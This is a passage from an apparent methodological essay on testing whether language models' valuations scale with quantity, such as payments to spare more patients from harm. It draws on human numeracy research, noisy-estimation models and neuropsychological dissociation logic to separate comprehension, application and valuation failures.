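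Andersson and Svensson also found that students who did better on probability or computation were more likely to offer more for the larger reduction. Only skill with probability was associated with payments closer to proportional to the size of the reduction, so a comprehension check made up of plain sums could miss that skill.

Motivation is another possible explanation, since students who tried harder on the test may also have thought harder about their payments. The researchers used course credits earned per semester as a rough measure of ambition. Credits were weakly linked to offering more for the larger reduction but not to proportionality, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

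The comparison between students, which uses only their first answers, is much less precise. In the lowest-scoring group, students asked about the larger reduction offered about 1% less than those asked about the smaller one, while in the highest-scoring group they offered twice as much. Both results are compatible with the expected 1.5 times because the margins of error are so wide.

A training experiment offers better evidence about cause. Chesney, Shoots-Reinhard and Peters, in *The Causal Impact of Objective Numeracy on Judgments*, had one group practice quick approximate arithmetic while another practiced a spatial memory task. The arithmetic group improved more on a numeracy scale and then judged risks more consistently. But consistent risk judgments aren't the same as proportional payments, and the training didn't improve scores on a separate test of symbolic arithmetic.

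### Number lines and the value of money

In *Assessing "Economic Value"* (2014), Dan Schley and Ellen Peters came close to measuring a size slope and a value slope in the same people. The 76 participants marked where various numbers belong on a line from 0 to 1,000. They also said how far they would drive for sums such as $5, $30 and $100 if the car and fuel were free, and the distance served as the measure of value (Association for Psychological Science, *What's the Value of a Dollar?*).

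For people who placed numbers less exactly, the value of each extra dollar fell faster as the amount grew. A second study found the same pattern, and another found a similar link with risky choices. Schley and Peters concluded that what $100 is worth to someone depends partly on how large "100" seems. The evidence is a correlation between two tasks, so careless answers in both could produce some of the link.

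*Intuitive symbolic magnitude judgments and decision making under risk in adults* (2020) did not find this link, as none of its measures of number skill predicted how curved people's values were. Bias on the number line did correlate with the curvature of probability weighting, the distorted sense of chances in prospect theory. The study tested decisions under risk, whereas driving for a known sum involves no risk, which may explain part of the disagreement. A tester who varies both a probability and a number of victims in the same scope test should fit a separate size slope for each.

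*Valuation and estimation from experience* (Olschewski, Newell and colleagues, 2021) compared valuation more directly with a matched estimation task. People watched streams of numbers shown in quick succession, then either estimated the average or named the lowest price at which they would sell the right to a random draw from the same numbers. Among 51 participants, prices were 4.8% below the true average and estimates were 1.6% below it. If the estimation error carried over in full to the prices, it would account for about a third of the undervaluation.

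That fraction isn't stable. When the numbers were more spread out, prices in the first experiment fell by another 4.4 percentage points and estimates by 1.7, so trouble with averaging could account for over a third of the effect on prices. In a replication with 58 people and simpler instructions, the effect on prices was 4.9 points, but the effect on estimates was only 0.3 and no longer significant, so trouble with averaging could account for less than a tenth.

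### How noisy numbers produce flat values

Some economists have worked out how imprecise number sense could flatten values by itself. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, start from the way people estimate how many dots are on a screen. They assume that the mind stores a number $n$ as a noisy signal $r$ on a logarithmic scale, and that the person has some expectation of which numbers are likely:

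$$r \sim N(\ln n,\ \nu^2) \qquad \ln n \sim N(\mu,\ \sigma^2)$$

Here $\nu$ measures the noise, and $\sigma$ measures how widely the person expects numbers to vary. The most accurate guess combines the signal with the expectation, which pulls large numbers down and small ones up. On average, the guess is

$$E[\hat n \mid n] = A\,n^{\beta} \qquad \beta = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\nu^2}$$

where $A$ is a constant. The exponent $\beta$ is a size slope. It is 1 without noise and 0.5 when the noise is as large as the expected variation.

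The same noise produces apparent risk aversion. Someone has to choose between a sure sum $C$ and a probability $p$ of winning $X$, and wants only to maximize the average payout. The person takes the gamble if $p$ times the best guess of $X$ exceeds the best guess of $C$. Each guess rises with its signal at the rate $\beta$ on a logarithmic scale, so the person takes the gamble half the time when

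$$p\,X^{\beta} = C^{\beta} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{X}{C} = \left(\frac{1}{p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With a 50% chance and a $\beta$ of 0.8, the ratio is 2.38. The person needs a prize of $23.80 to give up a sure $10, although a $20 prize would have the same expected value. The model doesn't assume that the person dislikes risk or cares less about each additional dollar. The required ratio is also the same for small and large bets, whereas standard theory predicts that people are almost indifferent to risk when the stakes are tiny.

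Khaw and colleagues found that people whose choices were more random were also more averse to small risks, as the model predicts. In a replication by another team, both tendencies correlated with a separate measure of imprecise number sense.

Their account matters for comprehension checks because it doesn't depend on people misreading anything. Someone may repeat the exact figures and still choose by a rough sense of their size. A check that only has people repeat the figures would never detect this.

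### Testing the noise explanation on a language model

Noise should leave traces in other tasks. Suppose a model's size slope is 0.25, and the logarithms of its size estimates for the same quantity have a standard deviation of 0.5. In this theory that standard deviation equals $\beta\nu$, so $\nu$ is 2. The chance of correctly saying which of two amounts is larger is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\ln(n_2/n_1)}{\sqrt{2}\,\nu}\right)$$

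where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For amounts that differ tenfold, this comes to 79%. A model that gets every such comparison right doesn't fit the theory, unless it compares the digits exactly and falls back on a rough sense of size only when it estimates or values something.

That exception also applies to GPT-5 nano in Marks and Vollberg's experiment. For noise to explain its exponent of 0.16 for isolated gains, the noise variance would have to be more than five times the expected variance. Yet GPT-5 nano was one of the five models that took at least 94% of the better gambles and at most 10% of the worse ones, which is hardly possible if it represented the sums that imprecisely. Noise could explain its ratings only if it used exact numbers to choose and imprecise ones to rate.

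A model with precise logarithmic spacing could recover every quantity exactly, so the logarithmic spacing that researchers have found inside language models is not evidence of noise. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports compression similar to the human mental number line. Cacioli found that the logarithm of magnitude explained 55% to 63% of the variation in distances between internal states, while the number of digits explained 8% to 15%. In the equations above, $\beta$ is 1 if $\nu$ is zero, however compressed the scale is.

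The precision of the spacing seems to depend on where the number appears. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, simple linear models recovered numbers almost perfectly from Mistral 7B's internal states when the prompts followed a rigid format. For numbers in scientific papers, where the same numeral can play many roles, they captured only 51% of the variation. The size slope should therefore come from questions set in the valuation story, since a general numeracy test may overstate how precisely the model represents the story's numbers.

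## Deciding what each pattern of results shows

After the runs, the tester has results from the comprehension checks, the matched control task and the valuations in several formats, along with the prediction written down at the start. Most combinations of results favor one explanation over the others. In this table, "flat" means that the valuations rise less than predicted, or the control answers rise less than the correct answers do, by more than the margin of error.

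| Comprehension checks | Matched control task | Valuations | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Any result | Flat | None until the model passes the checks |
| Pass | Flat | Flat | Suspect the answer format |
| Pass | Rises correctly | Rise only when the prompt supplies the total | Application failure |
| Pass | Rises correctly | Rise only when the quantities appear together | The stated value depends on context |
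| Fail | Any result | Rise | Another cue is at work |
| Pass | Rises correctly | Flat in every format, against a prediction set in advance | Valuation failure, for that good and that way of asking |

Some results will fall between the rows. If the control's slope is 0.7, for example, the ratio of the slopes describes the model better than a verdict does.

### When the checks fail

A model that can't tell whether a batch of medicine will harm 200 or 200,000 patients has no basis for paying more to spare the larger group, so its flat payments are not evidence of what it values. They also don't prove that misreading caused them, because the payments might have been flat even if the model had read the numbers correctly. The tester should rewrite the prompt until the model passes the comprehension checks, then run the valuations again.

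Bernheim and colleagues treat human choices the same way. People who misunderstand their options may still pick the best one by luck, but their choice doesn't reliably show what they want. A misunderstanding is therefore a good reason to set a choice aside, but a choice may still be unsound even if the person describes the options correctly.

If a model's payments rise with the harm even though it fails the checks, it may be reacting to something else that grows with the harm, such as the number of digits, the length of a list or a more alarming adjective. Or the check may be faulty, perhaps because the model always picks the first option. To find out, the tester can change the cue while keeping the harm the same. For example, 72 hours of pain last as long as 3 days, but the number 72 is 24 times as large as 3. A model that pays more to prevent the 72 hours is responding to the number. If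 its payment doesn't change and it passes reworded checks, the original check was probably faulty.

### When the matched task is flat

Suppose a model correctly answers that the larger batch harms 1,000 times as many patients, but its estimate of the refund bill is hardly higher for that batch. The model's values can't explain this, because estimating a refund bill involves no value judgement. The refund control and the valuation question share an answer format, so the tester should suspect the format first. The model may default to a stock round figure whenever it has to give a single dollar amount, or a limit on the scale may cut off the larger answers.

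The remedy is to change the format of both tasks, for example to a series of yes-or-no choices at different prices. If both lines then rise, the format was the cause. If only the control rises, something else explains why the payments stayed flat. The control may also require a step that the checks left out, such as multiplying by the $30 fee, so that step should have its own check.

### When values rise only with help

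In an application failure, the model gives the right number of patient-days when asked, and its payments rise when the prompt states that number but stay flat when the model has to come up with the total itself. This conclusion also requires the control calculations described earlier, which test whether the hint in a stated total is enough to raise the payments.

When payments rise with quantity only if the quantities appear in the same prompt, neither result is a better measure of the true value. Marks and Vollberg found this pattern in ratings of money. The tester should report both slopes and say which one matches the decisions of interest. The isolated slope is the better guide for an AI system that handles one complaint at a time, while the joint slope is better for a system that ranks a list of charities.

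### When values stay flat in every format

A tester diagnoses a valuation failure by ruling out other explanations for a flat answer. The model interpreted the amounts correctly and used them correctly in a task with the same answer format, but its payments still didn't rise with the quantity, whether the prompt gave it as a numeral, a ratio or a list. The tester had already ruled out legitimate reasons for a flat answer, such as satiation, when setting the prediction. The diagnosis could still be wrong if the tester has missed another explanation.

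*Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows why testing in one format isn't enough. In its dilemmas, acting would save some people and sacrifice others, and the ratio of saved to sacrificed ranged from 1:10 to 10:1. With text or captions, most models became more likely to act as the ratio improved. For LLaMA-3.2-90B, the probability of acting rose from 0.1 to 0.6. With images, the ratio often had less effect. A tester who used only images might have concluded that these models give no weight to how many people they save, but the models may have miscounted the people in the picture.

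### Single and double dissociation

The evidence for both application failure and valuation failure is a dissociation, in which the model does well on one task and badly on a matched one. Neuropsychologists have argued for decades about what such results show in people with brain injuries.

*Double Dissociation*, by the philosopher Martin Davies, recounts a problem with single dissociations that the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber described in 1955. Damage to both temporal lobes makes it harder to tell things apart by sight. If patients with this damage can still tell things apart by touch, that is a single dissociation. It doesn't prove that the area is specialized for vision, because the visual task may just be more vulnerable to damage there.

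Karl Lashley had seen something similar in rats. Rats with more than 15% of their cortex destroyed did much worse in a complex maze, but rats could lose as much as half their cortex and still run a simpler maze normally. This doesn't mean that rats have separate faculties for simple and complex mazes.

The main objection to a scope test with comprehension checks has the same form. The check may simply be easier than the valuation. Suppose a single ability $a$ governs both tasks, and a task of difficulty $d$ goes well with probability

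$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-d)}}$$

A valuation succeeds if it takes the quantity properly into account. If the model's ability with quantities is 3, the check's difficulty is 0 and the valuation's difficulty is 5, the model passes the check 95% of the time but succeeds in only 12% of its valuations. It fails because the valuations require more skill with quantities than it has, not because it has a separate problem with valuing things.

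### Matching the difficulty

The most direct reply is to make the control harder. For the contaminated medicine, the tester could say that three quarters of the patients will claim a refund and that each refund costs $30 plus $12 in postage. The bill is $6,300 for 200 patients and $6.3 million for 200,000. If a model gets both right without writing out its reasoning and still gives flat payments, weak arithmetic is an unlikely explanation. The valuation could still be harder in another way, since the model has to infer that the number of patients matters.

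The comprehension check and the scope question must also use the same answer format. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) looked for separate reading and writing abilities inside language models by disabling parts of them. Its comprehension test required a model to rank the right form above one competitor, while its production test required picking the right form from the model's entire vocabulary. Guessing succeeds half the time on the comprehension test and almost never on the production test. The study's three measures of selective damage mostly tracked overall damage to the model, with correlations between −0.88 and −0.97. A scope test has the same flaw if it compares a two-option check with an open question about money.

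The tester also has to test the gap between the tasks directly. *Patterns of linguistic and numerical performance in aphasia* did this with patients who had lost some of their language. It diagnosed a classical dissociation only if a patient was significantly worse than healthy people on one task and the gap between the two tasks was larger than in healthy people. It called the dissociation strong if the patient was impaired on both tasks but the gap was still unusually large. A model with a control slope of 0.6 and a valuation slope of 0.1 would resemble a strong dissociation.

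### Looking for the reverse pattern

Teuber's remedy was a second patient with damage elsewhere and the opposite problem, who can tell things apart by sight but not by touch. Together, the two patients make a double dissociation. If a single ability governs both tasks, a difference in difficulty can't explain this pattern, because each patient would need more of that ability than the other, which is impossible.

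This argument assumes that the two patients' minds had the same structure before their injuries. Neuropsychologists assume this about healthy people, but it is doubtful for models trained by different companies on different data. Testers should therefore look for the reverse pattern within one model.

*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* (Schmidt and Biafora, 2023) describes a version of double dissociation that suits these tests, in which one change to the experiment improves performance on one measure and worsens it on another. Suppose a model counts patients correctly when the prompt uses numerals, but pays the same amount however many there are. When the prompt lists every patient instead, the model miscounts them but pays more for a longer list. A single ability that helps with both tasks can't explain these results, because the change lowered the model's score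 on the check and raised the slope of its payments.

A respondent can also pass a check for the wrong reason. When a shape flashes by too quickly to see clearly, someone may tell squares from diamonds by watching for a flicker in one spot, without seeing the shape. Similarly, a model can pass a number comparison check by counting digits. So the check has to test the feature that is supposed to drive the valuation.

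A single process might also help one task and harm the other. *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes* (Dunn and Kirsner, 1988) therefore proposed a stricter test called reversed association, which requires the relation between the two tasks to change direction. For example, across three versions of a prompt, accuracy on the checks might rise from 60% to 80% to 99% while the payment slope rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and then falls back to 0.1. If one process drove both tasks, the slope should have moved in only one direction as accuracy rose.

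### What a double dissociation leaves open

Chance can produce a double dissociation. Juola and Plunkett, in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, found apparent double dissociations in a neural network with only one mechanism, and explained them as the tails of an ordinary bell curve. The risk grows with the number of models. If 20 models each have an 80% chance of passing each of two tasks, and the results are independent, there is a 94% chance that at least one model passes only the first task and at least one passes only the second. A tester who finds such a pair should run both models again on new prompts.

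Even a repeatable double dissociation doesn't show that two tasks use separate systems. In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, Chater gives the example of one person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another with the opposite pattern. Both foods pass through the same digestive system. Backup strategies can also produce a misleading double dissociation. Someone with an injured right hand can pick fruit with the left but can't write on a blackboard, while someone with injured legs can write sitting down but can't pick fruit. Healthy people use their legs and right hand for both tasks.

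Davies concludes that a double dissociation supports an inference to the best explanation, not a proof. This is a reasonable standard for scope tests too. Separate mechanisms are plausible in language models, since Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, found largely separate circuits for grammar and arithmetic in five models.

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers disabled the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for a task. Disabling language neurons caused grammatical errors but largely spared reasoning, while disabling neurons for physical reasoning led to wrong conclusions, written in well-formed sentences. A model might therefore answer a question about spending without using the circuits that could calculate the total, but neither result shows that this happens.

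### Models that know but don't use what they know

Models don't normally use everything they know, even when the question has nothing to do with values, so application failures are not a far-fetched explanation.

Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten open models questions such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer, and asked for each river's length in separate prompts. They did the same for nine other attributes, including the heights of buildings and the populations of cities. The models' numerical answers ranked the pairs correctly far more often than their direct comparisons did, and the smallest models' comparisons were barely better than chance.

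The order of the names had the largest effect. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position it chose more often. For the smallest models, a simple formula based on order, fame and word associations predicted the choices better than the models' own numbers did. Models with 32 billion parameters used their numbers more when those numbers were accurate, and written reasoning made models of every size more likely to use them. A scope test puts the numbers in the prompt, so a model doesn't have to recall them, but it can still answer without using them.

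Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, tested 18 models on whether they know when they need outside tools such as a search engine. In one condition, a model listed the tools a task would need without doing the task. In the other, it did the task and could call tools freely. For tasks that need no tools, such as translation, the scoring gives full marks for listing or calling none and zero otherwise, so the scores are simple percentages:

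| Model | Said it needed no tool | Used no tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 45% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | 8% | 45% |

GPT-5 usually judged correctly that it needed no tool but often called one anyway, while GPT-4o often listed tools that it then didn't use. One ability and two levels of difficulty could explain these opposite gaps, because GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4o both at judging what it needed and at acting on that judgment. GPT-5.5 and GPT-4o are a better example of a double dissociation, because GPT-5.5 was well ahead at judging and well behind at acting. Even so, GPT-5.5's extra tool calls may have been harmless caution rather than a fault, since it solved 87% of these tasks and GPT-4o solved only 59%.

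The third example concerns theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tested three open models on short stories. Llama 3.1 8B recognized a character's state of mind 99.4% of the time but correctly predicted what the character would do only 28.9% of the time.

Both questions had two options, so guessing would have scored 50%. Extra difficulty alone should have pulled the score toward 50%, but the score was far below that, so something was steering the model to the wrong answer. When the prompt restated the character's state of mind, the score rose to 63.2%. Restating it was like supplying a total, since the model could already produce that information.

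Help with one task doesn't always carry over to another. Worked examples raised the same model's accuracy at predicting behavior to 66%, but its accuracy at judging behavior fell from 26.2% to 14%. On a different benchmark, Qwen 2.5 7B did better at reasoning about how states of mind change than at identifying them, so the gap can also be reversed. Saxena and colleagues caution that an improvement doesn't prove the model already had the knowledge it needed, and that persistent errors don't prove it lacks the ability. The separate checks in a scope test provide some of the evidence needed to settle these questions.

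### Which answer is the model's own?

Suppose a model pays $500 to spare 8 patients from pain and $500 to spare 240, but raises the second payment to $15,000 when the prompt states that the larger batch causes 720 patient-days of pain. Only the $500 answer was unaided, because the added statement gave the model better information and perhaps a hint to pay more.

Economists face this problem when they ask whether to override people's choices for their own good. Bernheim and colleagues call a choice improvable if a planner who had the same information, fully knew the person's aims and could pursue them perfectly would choose differently. A choice can go wrong because the person misunderstands the options, fails to find the best one, or pursues the wrong aims. An application failure could be a misunderstanding of the options, if the model overlooks the total, or a failure to find the best one,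 if it knowingly takes a shortcut.

They compared three ways of detecting improvable choices, using people's tendency to take a sure sum over a gamble with a similar average payout:

| Method | Counterpart in a scope test | Result | What the method implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have people describe the options | Comprehension check | 75% took the sure sum after correct descriptions, 67% after incorrect ones | Caution is not a mistake |
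| Ask how confident they are in their choice | Asking the model how sure it is of its payment | 43% took the safer option when confidence was below 50 out of 100, 78% otherwise | A lack of caution is the mistake |
| Give them a version without risk | Matched control task | The same leaning toward the sure sum appeared where it was an error | Caution is the mistake |

The riskless version gave misleading results because many people mistook it for a gamble. The dispute over confidence is unresolved. When Bernheim and colleagues asked people why they were unsure about a risky choice, their top reason in half the cases was that they couldn't know what they would receive. The researchers concluded that many people were reporting doubt about the outcome rather than the quality of their decision.

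Enke and Graeber (2026), in *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*, repeated the survey with 206 people and added a follow-up question. Among those who gave this top reason, 74% said the uncertain outcome made it hard to know which option was best for them. This suggests that most people had understood the confidence question, although the follow-up offered only two answers, which may have pushed some of them toward that one. Enke and Graeber also suggest that odd choices linked to low confidence may reflect imperfect information rather than mistakes or unusual preferences.

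They would call a pattern a mistake only when several independent methods agree. In earlier work on impatience, they relied on low confidence, inconsistent answers to repeated questions, similar behavior in a matched task without delays, and a stronger effect when the problem became more complex. A tester can collect the same four kinds of evidence from a model. For example, if adding steps to the arithmetic makes the payments vary less with quantity, difficulty with the numbers is probably part of the reason.

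None of this shows that the $15,000 is the model's own value. Bernheim and colleagues warn that spelling out a feature can change a person's choice even if the feature is irrelevant to them, because people try to guess what the experimenter wants. Spelling out a relevant feature may change nothing if the person had already considered it.

Another of their experiments suggests a third way that supplying a total could affect a payment. People first calculated what the options paid, and more than 90% of the calculations were correct. When option B paid more, 93% of people chose it if they had needed to calculate only option A's payoff, but 84% chose it if they had needed to calculate only option B's. People seem to have distrusted their own arithmetic. Supplying the total might therefore raise a model's payment by removing doubt about a figure the model had already worked out.

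A useful further test is to let the model reason in writing without giving it the total. If it works out the 720 patient-days and raises its payment, there is a stronger case for treating the higher figure as its valuation, because nobody suggested that totals matter. If it works out the total and still pays $500, the prompt's wording probably caused the $15,000 payment. The unaided payment is still the better guide to what the model will do without help.

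### Why a valuation failure doesn't mean the model has no values

"Failure" here means that the prediction failed. Bernheim and colleagues doubt that any evidence could prove that people who fully understand their options and choose well by their own standards should have different standards. The same holds for a model that understands the number of patients and doesn't think it should affect the payment. A tester can show that the model departs from the principle that every patient counts equally, but the data can't show that the principle is right.

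A model may also value the kind of outcome more than the amount. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) estimated how strongly models favor various outcomes. Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, scored 2.91 for saving 60 humans, 2.27 for saving 2 humans and 1.95 for saving 60 orcas. Saving one jellyfish scored −1.90, so zero is only a reference point on this scale and the scores can't be used to calculate an elasticity. But the model ranked saving two humans above saving 60 orcas, and a model with no preference between outcomes would have no reason to do that consistently. The study also reports a gap between such scores and the models' behavior, so a model's stated ranking may not motivate it to act.

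The tester can look for values of this kind by keeping the number of patients fixed and changing the harm. If a model pays $500 to prevent severe pain in any number of patients, $50 to prevent mild pain and nothing to prevent a late delivery of office furniture, its payments clearly depend on the harm, though not on the number of patients. The offers in the bird study also barely changed with the number of birds, and few people would conclude from this that the shoppers valued nothing.
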